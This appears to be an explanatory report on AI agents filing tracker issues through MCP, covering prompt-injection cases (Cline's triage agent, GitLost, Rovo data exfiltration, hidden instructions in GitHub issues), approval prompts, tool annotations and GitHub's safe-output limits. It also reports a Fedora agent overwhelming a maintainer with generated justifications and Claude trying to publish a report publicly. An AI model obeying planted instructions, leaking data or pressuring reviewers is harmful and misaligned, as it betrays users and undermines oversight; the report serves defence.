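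A support desk has the same weakness, since its purpose is to take messages from outsiders. A month after Invariant Labs' demonstration, the security company Cato Networks showed a similar attack on Atlassian's MCP server. Willison (2025) summarised it in *Cato CTRL™ Threat Research*. An outsider submitted a support ticket, an employee had an agent process it, and the agent followed instructions planted in the ticket, using the employee's access. The outsider could then retrieve the data through the ticket.

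### What happened in 2026

The best-documented harm came from an issue-triage agent that Cline, a company that makes a coding agent, added to its GitHub project in December 2025. The triage agent ran on Claude, could run shell commands, and read issues that any GitHub user could open. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), its GitHub permissions covered little more than reading the code and writing issues. But it shared a cache with the job that published Cline's nightly releases and held the keys for releasing its software. An attacker could write an issue title that made the agent run commands and plant files in the cache, which the publishing job would later load.

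The security researcher Adnan Khan reported the flaw on 1 January. Cline didn't act on it until he went public on 9 February, and then removed the workflow within 30 minutes. While replacing the exposed keys, Cline deleted the wrong one. On 17 February someone used the key that was still active to release an altered version of Cline's command-line program, which installed OpenClaw on users' machines without their permission. It remained available for about eight hours. Cline found no malicious code and rated the impact as low, but whoever had the key could have released something far worse. Cline has since stopped using AI to triage issues.

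GitHub's own Agentic Workflows had a similar weakness. In July, Levi's *GitLost* described how Noma Labs, a security research team, filed a public issue that looked like a request from a sales manager. The team was attacking its own test projects. An automation assigned the issue, which started a workflow agent that read a file from a private repository and posted its contents in a public comment. GitHub had safeguards against this, but a small change of wording got past them. The attack worked only because the workflow had permission to read the organisation's other repositories. Noma Labs suggested that GitHub add a warning to the documentation, but GitHub had not done so when The Next Web's *‘GitLost’* covered the story, and had not answered questions from The Register.

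Two security companies found ways to get data out of Jira through Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant. Varonis showed that a single click on a prepared link could make Rovo send a user's data to an attacker. Atlassian fixed that flaw on 8 July, and the researcher who reported it received $6,000, according to The Hacker News (2026). PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes a second attack, in which a user uploads a document with planted text and asks Rovo to organise some Jira tickets. Rovo suggests changes to the tickets, but it also adds their contents to a web address and opens it, which sends them to the attacker's server. PromptArmor says that a support ticket could also carry the planted text. It reported the flaw to Atlassian in May, got a case number, followed up twice and published in August after hearing nothing more. The Hacker News could not confirm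 a fix as of 8 August. Neither security company reported that anyone had used these techniques against a real organisation.

Vendors have responded unevenly, partly because there is often no single faulty line of code to correct. Anthropic, Google and Microsoft paid the researcher Aonan Guan for reporting similar flaws in their GitHub agents but published no advisories, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*. Maintainers who use these agents may therefore not know that they need to change anything.

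### How often outsiders try it

Demonstrations prove that an attack can work, but not that anyone is attempting it, and most come from companies that sell protection. Nakibly and Babo, of one such company, Radware, looked for real attempts by scanning 142.7 million GitHub issues, pull requests and comments for text that GitHub hides from human readers but passes on to agents. They found 43 attacks, about one in 3.3 million items.

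Twenty-four of the 43 addressed an agent that the project ran, usually for triage. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attacker must have read the project's configuration first. Nineteen tried to steal secrets, and eight tried to make the agent give a false verdict, for instance that an issue had already passed its checks.

A bot for a small Discord game filed players' feature requests as GitHub issues, and the owner had a coding agent implement them. One player's request contained a hidden instruction to award that player a million points and keep it secret during review. Nakibly and Babo document the request, but not whether the agent implemented it. This set-up lets an issue take effect on its own, because a stranger's words go through a bot and a coding agent into the program.

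The researchers also replayed all 43 attacks against five current models, with simulated tools. Four never followed the planted text. The fifth, GPT-5.6 Luna, followed it in 8 cases, 7 of which involved a triage agent. Luna was the smallest and fastest of the five, and projects tend to choose small models for jobs that run on every new issue. The test gave each model only one response per attack, so the results are only a rough guide to what would happen in practice.

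The count is a minimum because it leaves out attacks in visible text, such as the attack through an issue's title that Cline's set-up allowed. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) reports 496 exploitable flaws in a sample of 13,392 workflows that use AI agents. Some attackers may be agents themselves. Datadog describes an account that claimed to be an agent and opened 16 pull requests and two issues within four days while trying to exploit open-source projects.

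Any one issue is very unlikely to contain an attack, but a large project that lets an agent read every issue will probably encounter one eventually. When Nakibly and Babo checked in November, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with the planted text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. An agent that searches closed issues for duplicates could read those.

### When an issue is only a proposal

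These worries are arguably overblown. Creating an issue doesn't change code, spend money or delete anything, and somebody can close a mistaken one in seconds. When an agent notices a failing test, filing an issue is safer than attempting a repair and more useful than staying silent. By this reasoning, creating issues is among the safest permissions to give an agent, and a company that forbids it may only push agents towards riskier actions or lose the information.

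The documented cases partly support this. Codex's report to Wokwi was useful and required very little of the maintainer. In the Cline incident, the damage came from letting the agent read strangers' text while it had shell access, not from its permission to write issues. GitLost and the Invariant Labs demonstration needed a way to publish something, but a comment or a pull request worked as well as an issue would have.

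The argument holds as long as a person reads the issue before anyone or anything acts on it. Then a wrong priority wastes a few minutes, and a chain can't grow faster than people approve its next steps. This review doesn't prevent leaks, because the information is exposed as soon as the issue appears. To prevent a leak, someone has to read the issue before the agent posts it, or the agent must not have access to anything the issue's readers shouldn't see.

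In many trackers, software reads the issue first. GitHub's *Agent of the Day* (2026) presents a triage agent that labels new issues several times a day, with "No human in the loop". A label is harmless if it only helps people sort their list, but it can start work if it triggers another automation. The team that owns the tracker decides what a label triggers, often after a developer has given the filing agent permission to create issues. A permission that was safe when granted can therefore become risky without the developer changing anything.

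A person's reading can also be too shallow to count as review. Someone rushing through a long triage list may not check a doubtful claim, and someone who reads the issue on GitHub's website doesn't see the hidden text that an agent will receive. In Fedora, the agent submitted incorrect patches and answered objections with generated justifications that "eventually overwhelmed the maintainer into merging the fix", as Williamson put it in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* (2026). Questionable code got into Fedora's installer even though a person had looked at it and had doubts.

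SEARCH-412 is a proposal while it waits in the search team's triage list. If the team later adds a rule that sends every issue with a priority of 1 or 2 to a coding agent, the next such issue will be an instruction to change the product. The checkout developer's agent will send the same tool call as before, and the agent and the developer may not know that the call now has a different effect.

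## Does asking a person to approve each action work?

The developer who asked for the checkout repair could have stopped SEARCH-412 if the code editor had shown the proposed issue and waited for a click. The Model Context Protocol specification states that a person SHOULD always be able to refuse a tool call. It also recommends that clients show the user a call's inputs before sending it, so that the user can catch private data in them.

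In technical standards, SHOULD marks a recommendation that a developer may set aside for a good reason after weighing the consequences, unlike MUST, which marks an absolute requirement. An application that files issues without asking anybody can therefore still comply with MCP. The specification also doesn't require any particular form of interaction, so a host may request approval through a pop-up or a line in a terminal. The tool call sent to the tracker has no field to record whether a person approved it.

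The company that makes the host decides whether it asks for approval, and users can then change the settings. GitHub's coding agent asks before it calls any tool that lacks a read-only label. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic stopped asking by default in Claude Code on its Pro, Max and Team plans, and an automated check now reviews each action instead.

### The four labels a host can use

A host that asks for approval only on risky calls needs a way to identify them. Servers can help by attaching annotations to their tools. Four of these describe the tool's behaviour, and each has a default that applies when a server omits it.

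| Annotation | What it tells the client | Default | Accurate value for a tool that only creates issues |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool changes nothing | false | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes may delete or overwrite, not just add | true | false |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | false, unless the server removes repeats |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true | Depends on who can use the tracker |

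The default values are the most cautious ones, so a client should treat a tool without annotations as potentially destructive. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol advise server developers to set `destructiveHint` to false for operations that only add data. A client that warns only about destructive tools will therefore not warn about an accurately labelled `create_issue`.

The non-destructive label is correct, since a new issue overwrites nothing. But a new issue can still leak a token, push a customer's report down the list or start a coding agent on the wrong job, and none of the four annotations covers these harms. A client can catch the call by asking a person to approve every use of a tool that isn't read-only, but then it will also ask about every comment and status change.

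### How GitHub, Atlassian and Linear label their tools

In February 2026, the source code of GitHub's server set `readOnlyHint` to false for `issue_write` and left out the other three hints. A client that follows the defaults for the missing hints will therefore warn that the tool may be destructive, even when the agent is only creating an issue. Clients vary in how strictly they apply the defaults, so some may not give this warning.

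GitHub's own coding agent has had the opposite problem of asking for approval too often. It approves a call automatically only if the tool has `readOnlyHint` set to true. A bug report from GitHub describes users getting prompts for tools that only read data, because some older tool names had lost their annotations. The developers decided not to treat tools without the annotation as read-only, because that would have approved too many calls automatically. In May GitHub added an automatic test that fails if any tool omits `readOnlyHint`, and all 97 tools passed.

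Atlassian's *Supported tools*, updated in November 2026, lists `createJiraIssue` and `editJiraIssue` as separate tools, so a host can require approval for one and not the other. An administrator cannot allow only one, because both belong to a permission group that the organisation grants or withholds as a whole. Agents reach less common operations through `executeRead`, `executeWrite` or `executeDestructive`, depending on the risk. A preview that Atlassian documented in June had a single `execute` tool for these less common operations, so a host could not tell a search from a write by the tool's name.

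Linear has done the opposite. At the end of 2025 its server had a `create_issue` tool, but Glama, a directory that inspects MCP servers, now lists `save_issue`, which both creates and updates issues. When an agent uses it to update an issue's labels, the new list replaces the old one, so any label the agent omits is removed. Scalekit, which sells a connector to Linear's server, sorts the server's tools into 43 that read, 29 that write and 12 that are destructive. `save_issue` doesn't fit well as either a write tool or a destructive one, because it only adds information when it creates an issue but can erase information when it updates one.

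Some hosts press server developers to label their tools. Anthropic requires a title and a read-only or destructive hint on every tool in its connector directory. Many developers evidently still leave these annotations out, since missing annotations account for 30 per cent of the directory's rejections, according to an Anthropic help page.

### Approving one action can approve another

Suppose the developer first sees an approval request for `issue_write` when the agent tries to report the failing search test. The issue looks fine, so the developer clicks "always allow". The same tool also edits issues, so if the host records that choice by the tool's name, the developer has also approved every later edit to any issue the account can change.

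A user of GitHub's server reported that when asked to close an issue and explain why it was fixed, an agent tended to replace the issue's original description with the explanation, when it should have added a comment. This is one person's experience with one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, but the tool allows any model to make the same mistake.

The host can avoid the problem by reading the `method` argument and asking separately about "create" and "update", but it then needs one rule for GitHub's tool and another for Linear's. The server can also split the tool. mattdholloway (2026), in *OSS granular PRs and issues toolsets*, complained that "you either get all of `issue_write` or none of it" and proposed eleven single-purpose tools for issues. One creates an issue, others each change a single field such as the title or the labels, and the rest manage sub-issues. The developers put them behind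 an optional setting, so people who don't know about it still get the combined tool.

### Why the labels are only hints

In March 2026 the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) published an account of what tool annotations can and can't do. They wrote that Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked during the original review how a client could use a label it couldn't trust. A malicious server can mark a tool as read-only and then delete the user's files. The maintainers compromised by treating every annotation as a hint. Clients must distrust hints from servers they don't trust, and each client decides how much weight to give the rest.

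GitHub, Atlassian and Linear have little reason to lie about their tools, so a more important limitation of their labels is that a tool's risk depends on what else the agent can do. Creating an issue in a public tracker is fairly safe if the agent has seen only public code, but the same call can cause a serious leak if the agent has just read a customer's billing records through another server. A fixed label on `create_issue` can't distinguish these cases because they differ in what the agent has read during the session. The maintainers recommend network controls or sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment) for anything that needs a guarantee.

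They also found that developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a hindrance and rely on sandboxes, while enterprises want more annotations than MCP has. Most clients treat a server as trusted once the user has installed it. In March, no client showed the annotations in its approval prompts.

Five proposals for new annotations or related features were open at that point. Model Context Protocol's *Tool Annotations Charter* set up a group in April to consider such ideas together, and its agenda lists four, all of which were still drafts in July:

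- checks that a client can run before a call
- labels for trust and sensitivity
- a broader set of annotations
- model preferences for tools

GitHub and OpenAI staff wrote the proposal on trust and sensitivity after running into gaps in their own products. Such labels could let a host detect that an agent has read private data and ask for approval before the agent posts anything publicly. The group is also discussing annotations that change from one call to the next, which could mark `issue_write` as additive when it creates an issue and destructive when it updates one. The group can only recommend changes to the specification, which still have to go through the usual process.

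### What people do with approval prompts

Better labels would help a host choose when to request approval, but the person's answer is useful only if they read the request. Most of the measured evidence comes from Claude Code, where the prompts are mainly about shell commands and file changes.

Users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are harmless and an attentive reviewer would approve them too, so that figure alone doesn't show carelessness. Users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for whole tasks, so they evidently can say no, although a plan contains more to disagree with than a single command.

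An experiment gives better evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. They knew they were taking part in a coding study, but not which behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused it. The classifier behind Claude Code's auto mode, a model that reviews each action, blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent).

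The classifier allowed 116 of the commands, and the testers refused only six of those. If people had reviewed all 116 with the same level of attention, the share of commands stopped would have risen from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent.

Testers also did worse in longer sessions, refusing about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early on and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. This fits what Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes as approval fatigue, in which people who keep clicking "approve" stop paying attention to what they are approving. But testers who got through many prompts may have been quick clickers from the start, which could explain part of the drop.

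The testers had less to lose than real users, because they worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. Anthropic was also defending a change to its own product. Its data from real use show a similar pattern but are less reliable. Among sessions its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent in auto mode. A model graded the harm. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

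### How often people turn the prompts off

Many users stop approving actions one by one. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports an earlier Anthropic study in which new users approved everything automatically in about 20 per cent of their sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at about 9 per cent against 5 per cent for beginners, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki. They seem to watch the work and step in when something looks wrong, rather than check each step. This can be a sensible way to supervise an agent if someone is actually watching.

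By mid-2026 a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that skips permission prompts. Anthropic found that 62 per cent of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had written a rule that lets certain shell commands run without a prompt. Some of these rules allow any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

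Such a rule could also let an agent bypass the approval prompt on the tracker's MCP tool. Even if the host asks before running `issue_write`, the agent could file an issue with a Python program that calls the tracker's API, and no prompt would appear. Rules this broad don't apply while auto mode is on.

Auto mode may not stop many bad issues. Its classifier targets actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and a mistaken issue in the company's own tracker is usually none of these. It is more likely to stop leaks. Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to publish a report on a public code-sharing site after an upload to an internal drive failed, and the classifier blocked it. The classifier also checks whether a code push or a pull request goes to a public destination. Anthropic doesn't mention a similar check for issues.

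### Would people read a prompt about an issue more carefully?

The experiment with dangerous commands doesn't settle how well people would review issues. A token buried in a hundred lines of logs is harder to notice than a command that deletes a database. To notice that SEARCH-412 is wrong, the developer would have to know something about the search code or rerun the test.

However, agents create issues much less often than they run shell commands. The usage figures for Atlassian's server work out at an average of one or two writes per user per working day. In Linear, agents create about twelve issues a day for the average company. The heaviest users exceed these averages, but most teams would probably have time to read every issue before an agent files it.

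A developer may get dozens or hundreds of approval prompts a day, and a prompt about creating an issue looks much like the rest. People might pay more attention if the host stopped asking about routine commands and presented issues differently, as it does with plans, but nobody has published a test of this.

GitHub has built something similar. In *Introducing MCP Apps Support in Insiders Mode*, mattdholloway announced that its server can show a form in the chat where the user edits a proposed issue before submitting it. The server doesn't create the issue until the user clicks "Submit", and it warns the model not to claim that the issue has been created before then. The user can remove a line from the log or lower the priority, whereas an ordinary prompt offers little beyond yes and no.

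However, the server skipped the form whenever a call included something the form couldn't display, such as labels or assignees, according to a June 2026 change to GitHub's server. Those are the fields most likely to set off other work. An agent could therefore create an issue with a label that starts a coding agent without waiting for the user, even though it had to wait when filing a plain bug report. The change adds a `show_ui` argument to make showing or skipping the form an explicit choice.

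In the same month, iulia-b (2026) proposed letting agents send a label as a suggestion, with a short reason, when they update an issue. When agents create an issue, the server drops the suggestion marking and treats the label as an ordinary one.

### Approval before filing or triage afterwards

A team can also let agents file issues freely and review them in its triage queue. Approval before filing interrupts the developer whose agent found the problem. That developer knows what the agent was doing and which machine it used, but may know nothing about product search. Triage gives the review to the search team, which can judge the report better and read several issues in one sitting, but has to spend time on issues from somebody else's agent.

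How useful an approval prompt is depends on whether the developer asked for the issue. A developer who did has already decided to file it and can use the prompt to check the wording. Otherwise, the prompt may be the developer's only chance to learn that the issue exists.

Triage comes too late to prevent a leak, which is a strong reason to require a draft in a public tracker, as *Copilot or Culprit?* recommends for bugs that agents find. In a private tracker, where the main risk is a wrong or trivial issue, it is probably better to judge the issue at triage. No study has compared drafts with triage for issues, so this judgment is based on who has the relevant knowledge.

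A triage queue that lists only issues without a priority can also miss issues that no person has triaged. GitHub's *Detecting Duplicate Issues* (2026) announced that agents can create "fully triaged issues", with the priority, area and dates already set. The same announcement introduced a warning about possible duplicates, but the warning appears in the form people use to create issues, and an agent that files through MCP doesn't use that form.

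When agents run without approval prompts, more of the checking also moves to the end. Anthropic says that at Team and Enterprise customers that adopted auto mode, people who use it produce about 25 per cent more pull requests. Auto mode may not be the cause, since keen users may have switched to it first, but someone still has to review the extra code. Agents at Nuro, a self-driving company, work overnight and return finished pull requests for review in the morning.

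### When nobody is there to answer

When a run is triggered at three in the morning, no developer is there to approve its actions. If the host asks for approval anyway, it can wait, refuse the call after a time limit, or go ahead. Waiting holds up the run until somebody arrives. Refusing means the agent never files anything, which defeats the purpose of scheduling it. Going ahead means the action runs without anyone having approved it.

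A better dialogue doesn't help when nobody is there to answer it. GitHub's form needs someone to click "Submit", and a server that pauses a call to prompt for the team that owns product search needs someone to reply. Auto mode can run for hours unattended, but it returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, so at night the work stops until someone responds.

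The host could save the proposed issue and ask someone to approve it in the morning. This turns the approval prompt into a triage queue outside the tracker, which would prevent leaks better than ordinary triage because the issue stays unpublished until a person has read it. But the failing test may have been fixed by then, and a person who finds forty saved issues has a strong incentive to approve them in bulk.

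Most triggered runs don't ask a person to approve each action. For example, a maintainer who sets up GitHub's daily status report approves about thirty issues a month by saving one file, before the agent has written any of them.

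## Which limits hold when no person is watching?

A maintainer who sets up a daily status report doesn't read each issue before the agent posts it, but can set limits that apply to every run. Some hold whatever the model outputs. For instance, if an agent has no permission to write to a tracker, planted text can't make it write there. Others depend on a check that may be wrong, such as using a second model to flag issues that look malicious.

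GitHub Agentic Workflows uses both kinds of limit. GitHub made it generally available on its Free, Team and Enterprise plans on 28 October 2026, according to *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability* (Rojas, 2026).

### How a request becomes an issue

GitHub built the system on the assumption that an agent will try to write things it shouldn't. One danger described in GitHub's *Under the hood* is an agent that files pointless issues until it overwhelms the maintainers. The agent therefore never gets permission to create an issue, only to request one. A run has five steps:

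1. A first job checks that the person or event that started the run is allowed to do so.
2. The agent runs in an isolated container with a read-only token. A firewall limits which websites it can reach, and the keys for the model and for other services stay in separate containers.
3. To file an issue, the agent calls a tool named `create_issue`. The server behind this tool can't reach GitHub's API. It checks the request's structure and adds the request to a file.
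4. When the agent has finished, a job with no permissions at all checks the file for malicious content.
5. Another job, which has permission to write issues, applies the maintainer's limits, cleans the text and creates the issue.

GitHub calls a write of this kind a safe output. The model calls the tool much as it would call a tracker's own MCP server, but the reply contains an identifier for the queued request, not an issue number. An attacker who takes over the agent completely can read what the agent can read and add requests to the queue, but can't write to the project directly.

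The tool also has stricter requirements for issues than the trackers' own tools. It requires a body of 20 to 65,000 characters, according to GitHub's *Safe Outputs*, so it would reject an issue titled "Search is broken" with no description.

The same arrangement can file issues in Jira and, experimentally, in Linear, without giving the agent the credentials. For Linear, the maintainer sets the team in the configuration, so the agent can't send an issue to the wrong one. For Jira, the agent supplies the project key itself.

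### A configuration, line by line

Suppose the online shop wants an agent to run its product search tests every night. The maintainer could write this file:

```yaml
---
on:
  schedule:
    - cron: "0 3 * * *"
  stop-after: "+30d"
permissions:
  contents: read
  issues: read
safe-outputs:
  create-issue:
    title-prefix: "[search-tests] "
    labels: [automated, needs-triage]
    max: 1
    expires: 7d
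    deduplicate-by-title: true
---
Run the product search tests. If one fails, report it in an issue.
```

| Line | Effect |
|---|---|
| `on`, `schedule`, `cron` | Starts a run at 03:00 UTC every day |
| `stop-after` | Prevents new runs after 30 days |
| `permissions`, `contents`, `issues` | Lets the agent read the code and the issues, and write neither |
| `safe-outputs`, `create-issue` | Lets the agent request new issues, but not edits, comments or code changes |
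| `title-prefix` | Puts "[search-tests]" in front of every title |
| `labels` | Attaches two labels to every new issue |
| `max` | Allows one issue per run, which is also the default |
| `expires` | Closes the issue after seven days |
| `deduplicate-by-title` | Drops a request whose title matches an open or recently closed issue |
| Last line | Tells the agent what to do |

The prefix and the labels let the search team find, filter or bulk-close everything this workflow has filed, but they don't prevent anything. The writing job adds them, so the model can't omit them.

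A stop time is meant to end reports that continue after everyone has stopped reading them. GitHub's documentation has given two starting points for this limit. GitHub's *Rate Limiting Controls* counts from the trigger, while GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices* counts from when the maintainer compiled the workflow. If a daily workflow had a 30-day limit counted from the trigger, the limit would never take effect, because every run would restart it. The setting also accepts a fixed date, which avoids the problem.

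Expiry keeps old issues from piling up, but it also closes correct issues that nobody has read, so it suits status reports better than bugs. For reports, `close-older-issues` also closes up to ten earlier issues from the same workflow once a new one exists.

Matching titles is a weak protection against duplicates because the model writes a new title each time. The maintainer can allow titles to differ by a few single-character edits, but "Product search test fails for accented words" and "Accented characters break search" differ by far more. Matching by label is much stricter. If the maintainer replaces `deduplicate-by-title` with `deduplicate-by-labels`, set to a label that all of this workflow's issues carry and no others do, the system drops every new request while an issue with that label is open and for 30 days after it closes. The search team would never have two of these issues at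 once, but it wouldn't hear about a second, unrelated fault during that time. If the file keeps both settings, the system drops a request only when the title and the label both match.

### How many issues the cap allows

The cap applies to each run, so the most issues that agents can create in a day is:

workflows × runs a day × cap

The table shows this ceiling for four set-ups. The last column assumes three minutes of triage per issue, about the time available for each of the forty-three issues on the hypothetical Monday.

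| Set-up | Most issues a day | Most in 30 days | Triage a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| One daily workflow, cap of 1 | 1 | 30 | 3 minutes |
| One daily workflow, cap of 30 | 30 | 900 | 90 minutes |
| One hourly workflow, cap of 1 | 24 | 720 | 72 minutes |
| Ten hourly workflows, cap of 1 | 240 | 7,200 | 12 hours |

Raising the cap in the shop's file from 1 to 30 could turn a brief daily task into an hour and a half of work. But a team can reach a similar total with the cap still at 1 by running the workflow every hour. If ten people each add an hourly workflow with the cautious default, they can create more issues than one person can read, even though each file looks reasonable on its own.

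These numbers are maximums, and the search workflow should file nothing on a night when all the tests pass. The cap matters most when something goes wrong, because it limits what an agent that makes mistakes or has been manipulated can do before morning. But if three tests fail for different reasons, an agent with a cap of one has to combine them in a single issue or leave two out.

Some output doesn't count towards the cap. With the `group-by-day` setting, later runs add comments to the day's first issue. GitHub's system can also open its own issue to report that a run has failed.

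If an event starts the workflow, strangers may determine how often it runs. By default, only people with write access or higher can start a workflow by opening an issue, but a project that wants an agent to triage the public's bug reports has to lift that restriction. The maintainer can then limit each user to, say, five runs an hour. At one issue per run, that still allows 120 issues a day from one user, and more from someone with several accounts.

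GitHub separately limits chains of issues. Issues created under its standard bot account don't trigger other workflows, which blocks the most direct loop. This may not help if the maintainer gives the job that creates issues a custom token, because the issue then comes from another account. A scheduled agent that goes through all open issues will also find the new one without any trigger, and GitHub's rule doesn't affect automations in Jira or Linear.

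By default, a workflow can hand only one issue per run to a coding agent. *Rate Limiting Controls* says this ensures "linear progression". It keeps *r* in the formula for chains at 1 or below for that step, so the chain can't branch there, but a chain with an *r* of exactly 1 can continue for ever. A workflow can now start up to three other workflows by default. If each of those starts three more, and so on, the fifth round has 243 runs. Other limits include a 20-minute limit on each agent's run and a daily limit on AI credits that can stop an agent from starting.

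### What the checks let through

The job that looks for malicious content uses a model, by default the same one that runs the agent. According to GitHub's *Threat Detection*, it checks whether the output shows signs of prompt injection, leaks a secret or contains a malicious code change. Any one of these makes the workflow fail and blocks the output. When both jobs use the same model, text that misled the agent may also mislead the check. Noma Labs got past GitHub's safeguards in July with a small change of wording.

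None of the three questions is about whether the issue is correct. A well-written report of a fault that doesn't exist contains no secret and no attack, so it should pass. GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) lists as a remaining risk that an agent may produce plausible but inappropriate content within its limits. It proposes monitoring, anomaly detection and periodic review, and at least the last of these needs a person.

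A "safe" output can still do harm, because the term describes how the system carries out the write, not what happens next. GitHub warns that outputs can publish content, change metadata or merge pull requests automatically, depending on the configuration. A maintainer can also have the workflow assign new issues to Copilot, which sends a mistaken issue straight to a coding agent. A staged mode only shows what the agent would have done, but it requires somebody to review the results.

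Issue creation is also on by default. If the maintainer leaves out the `safe-outputs` section, the agent can create one issue per run, with the workflow's name as title prefix and label. A maintainer who writes a workflow only to analyse code may therefore wrongly assume that it can't write because it lists no writes. To turn this off, the maintainer must set `create-issue: false`. The default is odd given the specification's own guidance to minimise implicit behaviour, although one labelled issue per run is a modest risk.

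All these protections apply only to writes that go through safe outputs. InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes that they don't cover direct write permissions or custom jobs. A maintainer who gives a custom job its own token to the tracker has to rebuild the cap and the checks for that job.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

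Agents that use a tracker's MCP server from a code editor don't go through this system, so other limits have to do the work.

The most basic limit is the scope of the token. A token that covers one repository keeps an agent from copying another repository's contents into an issue, even if the agent follows instructions planted by a stranger. Such a token would have stopped GitLost, which needed access to the organisation's other repositories. The NSA criticises GitHub's MCP server because users tend to grant it blanket access across private and public repositories. Scopes are too coarse for some purposes, though. GitHub's permission to create issues also allows editing and closing them.

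Read-only mode on GitHub's server stops agents from creating issues through it. The server's code, quoted in Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode*, removes every tool without a read-only label from the list, so the model isn't shown `issue_write`. Tool annotations like this label are normally only hints, but GitHub writes both the labels and the filter that enforces them, so the restriction works as long as the labels are accurate. About 17 per cent of users enable this mode, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). An agent that can also run shell commands may still be able to create an issue with GitHub's command-line program.

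Users can give an agent partial access by naming the individual tools it may use. A December example from GitHub (2025) gives an agent one tool for reading files and one for reading issues. Naming tools suits an agent that should write comments but not issues better than read-only mode does.

In a public repository, lockdown mode hides from the agent any issues, comments and pull requests written by people who can't push code to the project. If the agent requests one of their issues directly, the server returns an error. This keeps most planted text from reaching the agent, because attackers rarely have push access. It also keeps floods of junk issues from distracting the agent or using up its budget.

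GitHub lists issue triage and spam detection among the jobs for which a maintainer can reasonably turn lockdown off. Both jobs involve processing text from strangers, and triage agents were the main target of the attacks that Nakibly and Babo found. Lockdown therefore does very little to protect triage agents, though it protects coding agents well.

Agentic Workflows has a more gradual version called integrity filtering, based on both who wrote something and whether anyone has vetted it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* presents this limit on what the agent sees as the counterpart of safe outputs, which limit what it sends out. A maintainer could let an agent see a stranger's issue only after a trusted person has approved it, which is safer but means the agent has to wait for a human again.

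Secret scanning searches text for keys and tokens, which works because many of them have a recognisable format. GitHub uses it to block code pushes that contain known types of secret, and Agentic Workflows has its own step that removes secrets from queued output. A filter like this could have caught some of the tokens in OpenClaw's leaked environment variables. It doesn't work for a customer's complaint, an employee's salary or an unannounced product, which have no such format, and a scanner that reads only text won't find a billing record in a screenshot.

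### Controls for a whole company

The limits described so far depend on each developer or maintainer choosing them, but administrators can impose some limits on everyone. GitHub's enterprise customers can specify which MCP servers its Copilot clients may run, by listing allowed or forbidden servers. This keeps an employee from connecting Copilot to an unknown server, but doesn't control how many issues an agent files through an approved one. It also applies only to Copilot, so an employee could connect another AI application to the same unknown server.

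An organisation can stop agents from creating work items through Atlassian's server by withholding the permission group for creating and editing them, but this also blocks useful edits.

Lists of allowed or blocked tools need maintenance because servers change their tools. If a company had blocked Linear's `create_issue` by name and allowed everything else, its agents could have started creating issues again when `save_issue` replaced it. If the company had listed only the tools it allowed, its agents would have been unable to create issues until somebody approved the new name, which is more annoying but much safer.

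Rate limits on a tracker's API are a poor substitute for a cap on new issues. Online services usually set them to protect their computers from overload, and a computer can accept issues far faster than a person can read them. A limit of 100 calls an hour, for example, would be tight for an agent that searches and updates a lot, but would still allow 2,400 new issues a day. Protecting users' time would require a separate, much lower limit on new issues, ideally one for each receiving team, because that team triages them.

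### What the NSA recommends

On 20 May 2026 the NSA (2026) released guidance for organisations that use MCP. It makes nine recommendations:

- Choose MCP servers that somebody still maintains.
- Separate components and data by how far the organisation trusts them.
- Check the arguments of every tool call.
- Run tools in a sandbox with as few permissions as possible.
- Sign messages, and give them an expiry time and protection against replay.
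- Treat the output of each tool or model as untrusted input to the next.
- Log every tool call, with its arguments and the identities involved.
- Track known vulnerabilities and install the fixes.
- Scan the network for open or unauthorised MCP servers.

For trackers, the sixth may be the most useful. It implies that a coding agent shouldn't trust the instructions in an issue merely because the company's own triage agent wrote or labelled it. The guidance suggests checking an agent's output for length and forbidden words, and limiting its rate, before passing it on.

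Replay protection should also prevent the duplicates that Li saw when the network delivered one request twice. It wouldn't recognise a retry that the agent sends as a new message, so idempotency keys would still be necessary.

The NSA also warns that a server can gain new abilities after a user has approved it, often without asking the user again. To prevent leaks, it recommends sending outgoing traffic through a proxy that allows only specified addresses, and using local servers for private data. This proxy can't stop an agent from posting the data in a public issue at an approved address, such as GitHub's.

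The guidance covers security rather than the quality of work. It discusses how floods of requests can exhaust a server, but not the burden on people who have to read the results. It also predates the July revision of MCP, so some of its criticism is about sessions, which the protocol no longer has.

### Whether the limits work

The table of threats in GitHub's specification has a column headed "Effectiveness", but its entries describe what each limit is meant to do. The entry for the cap is "Prevents unbounded operations". There are no figures for how often an attack succeeds with and without a given limit, or how many bad issues the limits keep out.

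If the software works as designed, a cap of one allows one issue per run, and no experiment is needed to confirm that. Only testing can show how often the malicious-content check misses an attack or blocks a harmless issue. Maintainers should therefore rely more on permissions and caps than on that check.

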